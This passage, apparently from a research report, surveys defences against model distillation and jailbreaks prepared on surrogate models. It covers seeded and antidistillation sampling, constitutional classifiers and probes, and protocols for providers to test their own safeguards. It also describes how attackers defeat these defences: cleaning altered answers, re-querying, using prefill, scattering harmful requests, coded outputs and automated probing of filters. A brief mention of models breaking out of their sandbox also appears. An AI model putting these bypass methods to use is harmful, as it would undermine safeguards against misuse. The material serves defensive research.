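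**Anthropic's results.** The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that new measures cut the amount of reasoning that distillers extracted from Claude by 90–99%. Anthropic combined three measures:

- Limits on moving reasoning. The API checks that an encrypted block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. On several newer models, only the account that created the block, or an account linked to it, can use it. This makes stored conversations less useful to a distiller who has to open new accounts after a ban.
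- A two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, with a false positive rate that Anthropic puts below 0.1%.
- Bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests, which The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes as aimed at persistent abusers.

The 90–99% figure is Anthropic's own measurement of reasoning extracted on its platform. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that the figure doesn't show that the attackers gave up or aren't using other providers. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system.

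Some distillers may have switched to other providers. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes reports, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI. A company that wants better training data can use another strong model. Switching is harder for someone who wants to attack Claude in particular, because a surrogate trained on another company's model would probably resemble Claude less. But an attacker who only wants help with a harmful task may not care which model provides it, and will look for the least protected one.

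Anthropic's check may now return errors to developers whose software legitimately edits earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten it or change the available tools. They can choose to have the affected reasoning removed instead, but the model must then continue without it, which can greatly increase the amount of text they pay for. Anthropic first applied the check to accounts created from 31 August, where it saw the most abuse, then extended it to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It also offers tools that make the most common edits without failing the check.

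Even a false positive rate below 0.1% can affect many people. If that rate is per request, a provider that handles 100 million legitimate requests a day could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, so a few customers whose requests are wrongly blocked may pay for answers they never receive.

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, raises a different objection. Customers pay for the reasoning, and those who let a model work on its own need to read it to notice when something is going wrong. If an agent has misunderstood its instructions, its reasoning may show this well before it does something harmful, such as deleting the wrong files. A summary can preserve some of that warning only if it includes the relevant step.

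Hiding a model's reasoning does not prevent the attack that Angell and colleagues tested, because they trained their surrogates on ordinary final answers. Classifiers meant to detect attempts to extract hidden reasoning don't help either, because a request for a packing list or an article summary involves no such attempt.

Hiding a model's reasoning might still help. Angell and colleagues' targets were all older models that answer directly, whereas a newer model may work out in its reasoning whether a request is dangerous. A surrogate trained only on the final answers would have to learn when to refuse without seeing that step, so jailbreaks that work on the surrogate might fail more often on the target. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with a target that reasons before it answers.

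### Sharing random numbers between accounts

A provider can also use seeded generation to make answers less useful to a distiller without lowering their quality. This method relies on the random numbers a model uses to pick tokens. A computer produces these numbers from a starting value called a seed. The same model with the same prompt and seed will normally write the same answer again, but a new seed may change the answer.

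Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, propose giving similar questions from different accounts the same seeds. The provider sorts questions into groups by meaning and counts how many each account has asked in each group. If a question belongs to group $i$ and is the account's $a$-th question in that group, the seed is

$$s = \mathrm{SG}(i, a)$$

where $\mathrm{SG}$ is a secret function that gives every pair of numbers its own seed.

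Suppose 50 accounts each ask the same question about fractions as their first question in that group. They all get the same answer, so the distiller pays for 50 examples but gets only one distinct example. A customer who asks the question three times from a single account gets three independent answers, as they would without the defence. The provider doesn't need to know which accounts belong together.

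The simplest version of the method ignores what the question is about. If $K$ accounts send $T$ queries each, ordinary sampling gives the distiller $KT$ independent examples, and the gap between the student's performance on its training data and on new data is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. With shared seeds there are only $T$ different examples, so the gap is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. For 50 accounts, this gap is about seven times larger than with ordinary sampling.

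With groups of questions, the main part of the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{NT}$ instead, where $N$ is the number of groups the distiller's questions fall into. The defence is strongest when $N$ is much smaller than the number of accounts. A campaign of 50 accounts gets the benefit of about a tenth of its queries if its questions stay within five groups, but loses nothing by this measure if they fall into 50 or more.

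Diao and colleagues tested the method by using a 397-billion-parameter model to train much smaller ones. The table shows how many problems the smaller models solved.

| Test | Student | Before training | After ordinary answers | After seeded answers | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
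| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

The students still kept more than half of what they would have gained without the defence. The test also favoured the defence, because the simulated distiller asked every question in ten wordings. These wordings fell into the same groups, where they shared a seed 70% of the time. A distiller with enough different questions wouldn't need to rephrase each one so often.

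A further experiment, on image models, suggests the provider has to share most of the randomness for the defence to matter. Diao and colleagues simulated 50 accounts that collected a million images, and scored the student's images by how far they were from real ones, with higher scores meaning worse images. The score was 8.5 without the defence. It rose only to 9.2 when the accounts shared 70% of the randomness and the provider sorted 70% of the queries correctly. At 90% for both it was 21.1, and at 100% it was 29.8.

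Honest researchers who evaluate a model from many accounts would see less variety in its answers than they should, so Diao and colleagues recommend giving these researchers separate access without shared seeds. Diao and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who worked out how the provider groups questions could weaken the defence.

Seeded generation would probably do little against someone building a surrogate from everyday instructions. The 52,000 instructions in Alpaca cover so many subjects that they would fall into far more groups than a typical attacker has accounts. Diao and colleagues expect less protection in such cases. And because the instructions differ, two that shared a seed would still usually get different answers.

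### Antidistillation sampling

A stronger defence changes which words the model is likely to pick. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), by Savani, Trockman and colleagues, describes a way to favour tokens that still fit the answer but make a student worse when it trains on them. For each possible next token $v$, the provider uses the adjusted probability

$$q(v) \propto p(v)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda \Delta(v)}$$

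Here $p(v)$ is the model's original probability for the token, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. $\Delta(v)$ estimates how much harm the token would do to a student, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. When $\lambda$ is zero, the model answers as usual.

Suppose a model is choosing between two words with original probabilities of 70% and 30%, at a temperature of 1. If the less likely word has a $\Delta$ of 2, the other has a $\Delta$ of 0, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the defence multiplies the less likely word's weight by $e^1$, or about 2.7. This raises its probability from 30% to 54%. Over hundreds of tokens, such changes make the answer considerably different from what the model would otherwise have written.

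The provider can't measure the harm directly, since it doesn't have the attacker's student. It uses a small model of its own, the proxy student, and a task that it wants to protect, such as mathematics. It calculates which change to the proxy's weights would make the proxy worse at the task, makes a tiny change in that direction, and sees which tokens become more probable. Training on those tokens would push a student in roughly the same direction:

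$$\Delta(v) \approx \frac{\log p_{\text{proxy}}(v;\ \theta + \varepsilon g) - \log p_{\text{proxy}}(v;\ \theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the proxy's weights, $g$ for the direction that increases its error on the task, and $\varepsilon$ for a small step. The method assumes that tokens that harm the proxy will also harm the attacker's student, which may be a different model.

This protection gives every customer worse answers. Libon and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at about 40% for the student and 20% for the teacher. Few companies would accept noticeably more wrong answers from their model to make it harder to copy.

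The damage can also be obvious. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) shows failures of antidistillation sampling and a related defence, DOGe, including contradictions, words from other languages and endless repetition. Under DOGe, one answer to a simple problem about flowers switched to Chinese mid-sentence and then repeated a single character without stopping.

### How the result depends on the attacker

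An attacker can edit or discard the API's answers before training on them. *DistillGuard* (2026), by Jiang, tests defences against an attacker who does neither, on the grounds that any defence that fails this test will also fail against a more capable attacker. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a defence works, because even a careless attacker would probably remove an answer that repeats one character a thousand times.

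Libon and colleagues propose that any claim that a defence works should state the attacker's query budget, data budget and interface profile (everything the API lets a customer send and see). They then tested antidistillation sampling with the same models and 5,231 school mathematics problems as the original study, at five strengths that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy. Small changes in the assumed attacker reversed the conclusion.

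| What the attacker does | Queries | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the answers as they arrive | 5,231 | At the higher strengths, worse than with no distillation at all |
| Deletes repeated passages first | 5,231 | Better than with no distillation, at every strength |
| Also asks again after wrong answers | At least 10,462 | Almost full recovery at the three lowest strengths |
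| Also supplies the first word of each answer | Up to 20,924 | Almost full recovery at every strength |

Deleting the repeated passages needs no extra queries and no knowledge of how the defence works.

Attackers can weaken this defence by repeating queries, which is hard to prevent because honest customers also have to repeat their questions when the defence makes the model give more wrong answers. At 70% accuracy, customers need an average of at least 1.4 attempts for each correct answer. The stronger the defence, the more repeat queries the provider has to allow, and attackers can use that allowance too. When Libon and colleagues gave the attacker the same allowance as customers, the student recovered almost completely at the higher defence strengths.

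The result for the last attacker depends on prefill, which lets a user write the beginning of the model's answer. Starting the answer with a single ordinary word raised the student's accuracy by about five percentage points, because the altered answers became much less erratic once they had a sensible start. A provider that uses this defence should therefore turn prefill off. Anthropic removed the option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek still offers it. More generally, a provider has to repeat its tests whenever it adds an API feature, even one that seems unrelated to distillation.

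Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues argue for testing defences against students that concentrate on the most useful examples, and Libon and colleagues report that such students overcome much of the protection. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that students trained on altered answers easily overcome the defences after a further round of learning from their own attempts.

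All of these tests measured capability. Neither Libon and colleagues nor Diao and colleagues tested whether altered answers made a student represent prompts less like its teacher, or whether jailbreaks prepared on the student transferred to the teacher less often. Lower mathematics scores don't establish either effect, because an inaccurate copy can still be good for preparing attacks on its teacher.

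Altering answers might work better against an attacker training a surrogate than against one copying capabilities. Everyday instructions often have no single correct answer, so the attacker can't keep asking until the answer is right. Altered text is also a less accurate sample of how the target normally writes, so a student trained on it could resemble the target less.

But there is also reason to expect little effect, because antidistillation sampling chooses tokens to lower a distilled model's performance on one task, without considering refusals or representation similarity. A provider could try replacing the task with a measure of how closely the proxy resembles the target. It would then need to test whether this reduced transfer from real surrogates and how much it harmed ordinary answers.

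### Altering answers only for suspects

Providers can spare most customers by altering answers only for accounts they suspect, as the US agencies suggested in September. *Antidistillation is Cheap* takes this approach but changes the style of the answers instead of favouring harmful tokens. A secret calculation based on details of each request determines the change, so an attacker can't easily work out the pattern and reverse it. Before training their student models, the researchers removed answers that never ended or never reached a result, which makes the test more realistic than training on every answer.

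Disguising the target's style would reduce the benefit of distillation if picking up that style explains some of the improvement in transfer that Angell and colleagues found. If the improvement comes mainly from shared representations, a surrogate might still acquire those from the content of the answers.

A provider can also plant false information for a distiller to copy. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the API secretly added descriptions of nonexistent tools to some sessions. A student model trained on records of those sessions could learn to call these tools. A provider could plant false facts in answers in the same way, but customers might believe them.

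Diao and colleagues describe older defenses for classifiers that tried to limit that risk by giving wrong answers only to unusual inputs. Customers who ask typical questions then get unaltered answers, but so does an attacker who asks typical questions.

Planted information can also serve as evidence of copying. If a rival's model repeats an invented fact that appeared only in one provider's answers, it was probably trained on those answers. A watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, can similarly leave traces in a student model even when only a small part of its training data contains the pattern. Both methods are useful against a company that releases its copy to the public. But an attacker who uses a copy only to prepare jailbreaks can keep it on their own computer, where the provider can't examine it. There is also little reason to expect a few false facts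 to change which jailbreaks transfer.

Altering answers for suspected attackers works only as well as the provider can detect them. If a provider with 100,000 legitimate accounts wrongly flags 0.1% of them and correctly flags 40 of the 50 accounts in a campaign, 100 of the 140 accounts that receive altered answers belong to honest customers. Those customers could complain if their accounts were blocked, but they may never find out that their answers are subtly worse. An attacker who asked varied everyday questions would usually escape detection and receive unaltered answers.

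## Blocking the attack when it reaches the target

Jailbreaks prepared on a surrogate still have to work on the target, where the provider can use external safeguards. An input filter checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the customer sees it.

### Why a separate filter helps

Angell and colleagues recommended external safeguards, such as filters, because a surrogate copies the model but not the filter. The surrogate learns from the target's answers to benign questions, which a filter normally passes on unchanged. Those answers contain almost no information about what the filter blocks, so the attacker can't tell from the surrogate alone which jailbreaks would get past the filter.

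To learn about the filter directly, the attacker has to send it requests that it might block. A filter therefore moves part of the attacker's search back to the provider's servers, where the provider can log it.

The filter may also be harder to beat than the model. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, researchers who attack companies' safeguards to test them say that jailbreaking the main model is much easier than getting past the classifiers that guard it. If so, a surrogate helps mainly with the easier part of the attack.

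Suppose 30% of the jailbreaks prepared on a surrogate get past the target's own refusals, and 5% get past the filter. If the two failures are independent, 1.5% (0.30 × 0.05) get past both.

But a story that makes a harmful request look innocent to the model may make it look innocent to the filter too. The next table splits 1,000 jailbreaks into 100 that are well disguised and 900 that are not, and assumes that the failures are independent within each group.

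| Jailbreaks | Number | Get past the model | Get past the filter | Get past both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well disguised | 100 | 90 | 40 | 36 |
| Others | 900 | 210 | 10 | About 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 50 | About 38 |

The model still lets through 30% of the jailbreaks and the filter still misses 5%, but 3.8% now succeed instead of 1.5%. In the worst case, everything the filter misses also gets past the model, and 5% succeed. A provider should therefore measure the filter's miss rate on jailbreaks that have already got past the model, which is about 13% in this example.

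### Combining several filters

Real filters do tend to miss the same attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports tests of 19 jailbreak methods and 15 defences. Three of its output filters, used separately, reduced successful attacks by 67.0%, 70.8% and 67.2%. If their failures were independent, using all three would leave about 3% of the successful attacks. In fact it left 13.3%. (The comparison is rough, because each figure is an average over several attack methods and counts the best of many attempts.)

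The researchers chose five of the most effective attacks, then discarded the defences that most harmed ordinary answers. They tested the remaining combinations on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two older models that are easy to jailbreak, and recommended three combinations for different priorities.

| Priority | Defences | Fewer successful attacks | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
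| Security | Two input filters, a change to the prompt, three output filters | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |
| Answer quality | Two input filters, two output filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Low memory use | Two input filters | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

Splitting filters between input and output worked better than putting them all at one stage. Four input filters reduced attacks by 95.4%, about as much as two input and two output filters did, but they lowered answer quality by 11.5%, compared with 7.8% for the split setup.

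A filter that looks for improbable text, and so tends to miss fluent jailbreaks, reduced attacks by only 19.2%.

On two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, the three combinations reduced attacks by 84.8% to 100%. The two larger combinations also blocked 7.2% to 8.0% of 250 harmless prompts, while the pair of input filters blocked 1.2%. These prompts were designed to resemble harmful requests, so the rates for ordinary traffic should be lower.

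The figures probably overstate the protection against a determined attacker, because the researchers chose attacks that had succeeded against undefended models and did not adapt them to the filters. Some of the attacks came from surrogates, but the researchers did not distil any surrogate from its target.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of filters built for a commercial model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemistry, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids help with acquiring restricted ones. The permitted categories are meant to keep the filters from blocking every question about chemistry.

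A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes example prompts for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The examples are then translated and paraphrased, and some are rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. If a new danger appears, the developers can change the list of categories and generate new examples.

Sharma and colleagues used this data to train two classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other estimates, after every token of the answer, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the answer stops. Customers can therefore start reading immediately instead of waiting for the whole answer to be checked.

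Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of the first version of its classifiers on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of the prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

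Anthropic also paid people to attack an earlier prototype. Over two months, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

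Later testing showed that attackers could get past the filters by scattering a harmful request through harmless-looking material, or by having the model answer in coded language that looked harmless to a filter that checked the output without the prompt. These disguises made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with another, so a successful jailbreak may still give the attacker poor help.

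One apparent universal jailbreak of the prototype turned out to be a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer. A provider therefore has to test the whole system as customers use it, not only the classifier.

The next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), replaced the two separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This classifier was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run, so the system ran a cheaper check first and sent the classifier only the exchanges it flagged as suspicious.

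In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the activations that the target produces anyway as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores decided whether to block:

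$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The table compares the versions. A "serious jailbreak" is one that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Refused share of customer traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
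| First version, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that the final system uses roughly 1% extra computing when it guards Claude Opus 4. The system refused 0.05% of requests in a month of traffic. That figure includes correct refusals, so at most about 500 requests in every million were wrongly refused. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but refusals fell by only about a third compared with the rebuilt first version.

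The evidence that the final system is harder to jailbreak is encouraging but limited. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on roughly 198,000 attempts and found one serious jailbreak, which was not universal. At the first version's rate, that many attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Outside the paid programme, experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks of the system in the third row.

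The final system partly addresses the problem of shared failures. Cunningham and colleagues compared different detectors' scores on the same jailbreak attempts and found that the probe's scores were less similar to an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were to each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

Against attacks prepared on a surrogate, though, the probe may have a weakness that an external classifier lacks. It reads the target's activations, and distillation makes a surrogate's representations more like the target's, so a jailbreak that produces harmless-looking activations in the surrogate may be more likely to do so in the target. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test this, but it is a reason to base the decision partly on a separate classifier.

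These classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute took five hours to develop jailbreaks for biological misuse, but ten minutes to develop those for other harmful content. The institute eventually jailbroke every system it tested.

A model with no universal jailbreak may still be vulnerable to narrower ones, and a narrow jailbreak may be enough for an attacker who needs the answer to a single question. In June 2026, after a jailbreak led the US government to order the suspension of two Claude models, Anthropic called the jailbreak potentially "narrow, non-universal", according to Willison (2026).

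### Turning transfer into a defence

Providers can also use transfer to detect attacks. If a jailbreak written for a large model also works on small ones, a provider can test each prompt on a small model first. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* describes such a screen. A draft model with about 130 million parameters writes 20 answers, which the customer never sees. An existing filter, LlamaGuard 2, judges each answer, and the system blocks the prompt if the filter rates more than 15% of them unsafe.

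A jailbreak can be detected even if it works on the draft model only some of the time. Harmless prompts almost never produced unsafe drafts, so even four unsafe drafts out of 20 are a strong sign of a jailbreak.

The screen reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average compared with the same filter reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for strings found by gradient search but only about 8% for AutoDAN, a method that writes more fluent jailbreaks. Known results suggest that fluent jailbreaks also transfer best between large models, so the average may overstate how well the screen defends against attacks prepared on surrogates.

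The screen detected attacks much faster than a filter that waits for the target's full answer. For AutoDAN attacks on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, it cut detection time from 101.6 seconds to under one second. It also missed 17.38% fewer jailbreaks than the filter on average, although the difference varied widely between attacks and models.

The screen blocked about 2% of harmless prompts, the same as the filter alone. Across a million harmless requests, that would be 20,000 wrongly blocked, 40 times Anthropic's reported rate. The two figures come from different sets of prompts, so the ratio is only a rough guide. A provider might use such a screen only for accounts it already suspects.

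An attacker who knows about the screen could look for jailbreaks that work on the target but not on the draft model. The researchers argue that this would be difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens, but they didn't test it. Distillation might help the attacker, since a surrogate that closely resembles the target could yield jailbreaks that depend on the target's particular weaknesses. The provider could respond by distilling the target into a private draft model, which would share more of those weaknesses.

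*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence built on a surrogate. It relies on jailbreaks being fragile. Attackers usually find them by making many small changes to a request that the model refuses, so another small change may bring the refusal back. The detector repeatedly disturbs a prompt slightly and flags it if any version makes the model refuse. Harmless prompts rarely produce a refusal however the detector disturbs them.

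The method needs access to a model's internal representation of words, so Lin and colleagues developed it on open models. To protect GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5, whose weights are private, they used a surrogate model to find useful disturbances, translated these back into words and sent the altered prompts to the target model.

| Target | Jailbreaks detected with one altered prompt | Jailbreaks detected with many |
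|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18–33% | 56–71% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 22–27% | 76–83% |

Lin and colleagues report false alarm rates of 0% to 2% only for the open models, where they could disturb the representations directly. They don't report rates for GPT-4.1 or Gemini-2.5, and each extra altered prompt gives a harmless request another chance to trigger a refusal. If each altered prompt had an independent 0.5% chance of doing so, using 50 would wrongly flag 22% of harmless requests.

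The provider of the target has the weights, so it doesn't need a surrogate to run the detector. The search would still take compute, especially for harmless prompts, because it stops early for a jailbreak but uses its whole budget for a harmless prompt. On the open models, the detector remained fairly effective when attackers adapted to it. The strongest adapted attack succeeded 17% to 33% of the time, compared with 10% to 29% for the same attack without adaptation.

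### When attackers probe or imitate the filter

Attackers can study any filter they can query. The UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that automated probing had found universal jailbreaks that passed filters deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Providers have at least three ways to make such probing harder.

Providers can act on accounts as well as individual requests. The probing took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's filter and 800,000 against OpenAI's. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, 2026) notes that these queries set off many flags. The companies had exempted the researchers' accounts from bans, but the institute says repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on ordinary accounts. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests, because better classifiers alone may not be enough. Both companies have since added specific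 protections.

If a third of the 660,000 queries set off the filter and the provider suspended each account after five flags, the attacker would need 44,000 accounts. That is almost twice the total that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese laboratories in February.

Suspensions are much less effective against an attacker who has prepared jailbreaks on a surrogate and doesn't probe first. At the 3.8% success rate in the earlier example, the attacker needs about 26 attempts on average, which six unlinked accounts can make even if every failure is flagged. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* mentions a milder response: applying stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations. Anthropic says it may do this.

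**Revealing less about refusals.** In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a system with an input filter, a safety-trained model and an output filter. Their attack succeeded on 71% of harmful requests when they could see which of the three had blocked each failed attempt. It succeeded on 33% when they prepared it on one such system and then used it on another that they couldn't query in advance.

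That comparison shows that an attack prepared on imitation filters can transfer to real ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of informative refusals, because the second attacker also had no chance to practise on the target. McKenzie and colleagues advise providers not to build their filters from publicly available models, and to make every refusal look the same and take the same time.

Uniform refusals leave honest customers unable to tell whether to reword a question or complain about a mistake. They are also hard to combine with streaming, since an answer that stops halfway reveals that the output filter blocked it. They would not have prevented the institute's attack, because the attackers needed to know only whether the filter had blocked a request.

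**Retraining the filter often** may help, because a jailbreak prepared against last month's version may fail against this month's. A constitution makes it fairly easy to generate the new training data. The evidence that frequent retraining works is indirect. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that of the jailbreaks known to the security company 0DIN, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, where testing ended early because access was suspended. These counts don't separate the effect of better filters from that of better safety training. Anthropic could have tested classifier updates against live attackers in its public demonstration, but it deliberately left the classifiers unchanged.

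## Testing a model and its safeguards against a surrogate attacker

A provider can measure how much distillation would help an attacker by running the attack on its own system. It distils its model into several students, prepares jailbreaks on each, and counts how many work on the original. It then does the same with undistilled versions of those students. Some of these jailbreaks will work too, and the difference between the two counts is what distillation added. Angell and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on public models with no external safeguards, but a provider can run it on its commercial model with every safeguard on.

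The test produces working jailbreaks, and possibly models that refuse less than they should. The provider should keep both on isolated machines and limit who can use them.

### Setting the attacker's budgets

The provider should set the simulated attacker's capabilities before seeing any results, so that it can't choose a budget that makes its defences look good. Libon and colleagues' query budget, data budget and interface profile describe what an attacker can collect. A surrogate attacker also needs computing power for training and searching, and some number of attempts on the target. The provider should fix both the number of outputs collected and the computing power for training, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, notes that a student model's capabilities depend partly on each.

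A provider can use its own defences to estimate how many answers an attacker could realistically collect. Suppose a new account can send 100 requests a day, an attacker could keep 50 accounts unlinked, and reviewers would usually ban such a group within four days. The attacker would get about 20,000 answers. The provider might then test budgets of 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 52,000 answers, the last being the number that Angell and colleagues used.

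The test team should collect the target model's answers through the public API, so that it trains the student models on the same summarised or altered text that customers receive. The queries should include varied everyday instructions, because monitors that check only the queries almost always miss those. If the people who review alarms don't know about the test, the team can also find out whether they would notice a real attacker collecting answers.

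### Training the students and the controls

The students should come from at least two public model families unconnected to the provider, and should include the largest models a serious attacker could afford to train. The provider trains one copy of each student on the first 1,000 answers, another on the first 5,000, and so on. Because each larger set contains the smaller ones, a change in transfer is more likely to reflect the amount of data than a different choice of questions.

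The tester keeps an undistilled copy of each model to check whether distillation changed its safety. In Jahan and Sun's medical experiment, the surrogate was safer than its teacher before training but gave unsafe answers more often than the teacher afterward, so the training itself made it less safe.

Another control is a student trained on a different company's answers to the same questions. Comparing the two students shows whether any gain comes from imitating this particular target. If it doesn't, making the target's answers harder to learn from would achieve little.

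Jahan and Sun trained their surrogate without any refusals, and a simple automated search then succeeded against it 100% of the time in the settings they sampled. Before using a surrogate, the provider should check that it still refuses plain harmful requests about as often as it did before training.

Every student should get the same search methods and the same computing time per request. At least one method should produce fluent text, since in Angell and colleagues' study, jailbreaks that use a persona transferred better than those that use ciphers. Two students trained on identical data can differ by chance, so the provider should repeat each training run. The cost needn't be high, since Jahan and Sun made their 8-billion-parameter surrogate for about $12.

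### Comparing the students with the target directly

Unlike an outside attacker, a provider can look inside both the target and the students, so it can directly measure how similar their representations are. It should do so on prompts it kept out of the training data. These measurements help explain the transfer results.

| Similarity after distillation | Transfer after distillation | Likely explanation |
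|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Distillation helps the attacker, and similarity may be part of the reason |
| Higher | Unchanged | The target resists jailbreaks that work on similar models, or the search methods were weak |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The students were poor copies, so a better-equipped attacker might still succeed |
| Unchanged | Higher | The students learned something useful that the similarity measure misses, such as when the target refuses |

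Without the similarity figures, a provider couldn't distinguish the second row from the third, and might think its model was safe when the students it had trained were just poor copies.

Measuring similarity doesn't require jailbreaks or a judge, so a provider can also use it to compare many possible changes to its outputs, then run the full transfer test on the most promising ones. It can't replace the full test, because similarity did not rise in step with transfer in Angell and colleagues' experiments.

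It is fairer for the provider to attack with the saved version of a student that best predicts target answers the student has not seen, since a real attacker could also identify that version. The provider should not choose by similarity, because a real attacker has no such information.

The provider can also use the weights to run the same jailbreak search on the target. This estimates what an attacker with a perfect copy could achieve. Suppose 20% of requests succeed with jailbreaks from undistilled students, 30% with jailbreaks from distilled ones, and 60% with jailbreaks prepared on the target. Distillation has closed a quarter of the gap in success rate between an undistilled student and a perfect copy.

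### Testing the model alone and the whole system

The provider tries each jailbreak on the target once with the external safeguards off and once with all of them on. The first result shows how well the jailbreaks transfer to the model, and the second shows how much harmful help an attacker would get.

Small differences in set-up can change the results considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model handled 94.67% of plain harmful requests harmlessly through the API with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its model), and 99.53% with the system prompt used on Anthropic's website. Failures were therefore about 11 times as common without the system prompt. Neither figure includes the extra safeguards that protect the model in normal use.

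The test team also has to record which model wrote each answer. When the filters on Claude Fable 5.2 block a cybersecurity or biology request, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A harmful answer from the older model is a failure of the whole system, but it isn't evidence that the jailbreak transferred to Fable.

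A filter that blocked every request would pass any jailbreak test, so the provider needs to send harmless requests through the same system and count how many it blocks. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which tests a defence on 33 public models, evaluates defences on both their security and their effect on ordinary requests.

The provider can then plot transfer against the query budget. The table below gives invented results for one student and 300 harmful requests, each with its own jailbreak.

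| Answers collected | Similarity | Successes on the model alone | Successes with all safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 60 (20%) | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 69 (23%) | 2 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 84 (28%) | 5 |
| 20,000 | 0.41 | 87 (29%) | 3 |
| 52,000 | 0.42 | 90 (30%) | 4 |

In this example, 24 of the 30 extra successes come from the first 5,000 answers. A rate limit that stopped the attacker at 1,000 answers would prevent most of the gain, but a limit of 20,000 would prevent almost none of it. The numbers in the last column are too small to show a trend.

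### Deciding what counts as a success

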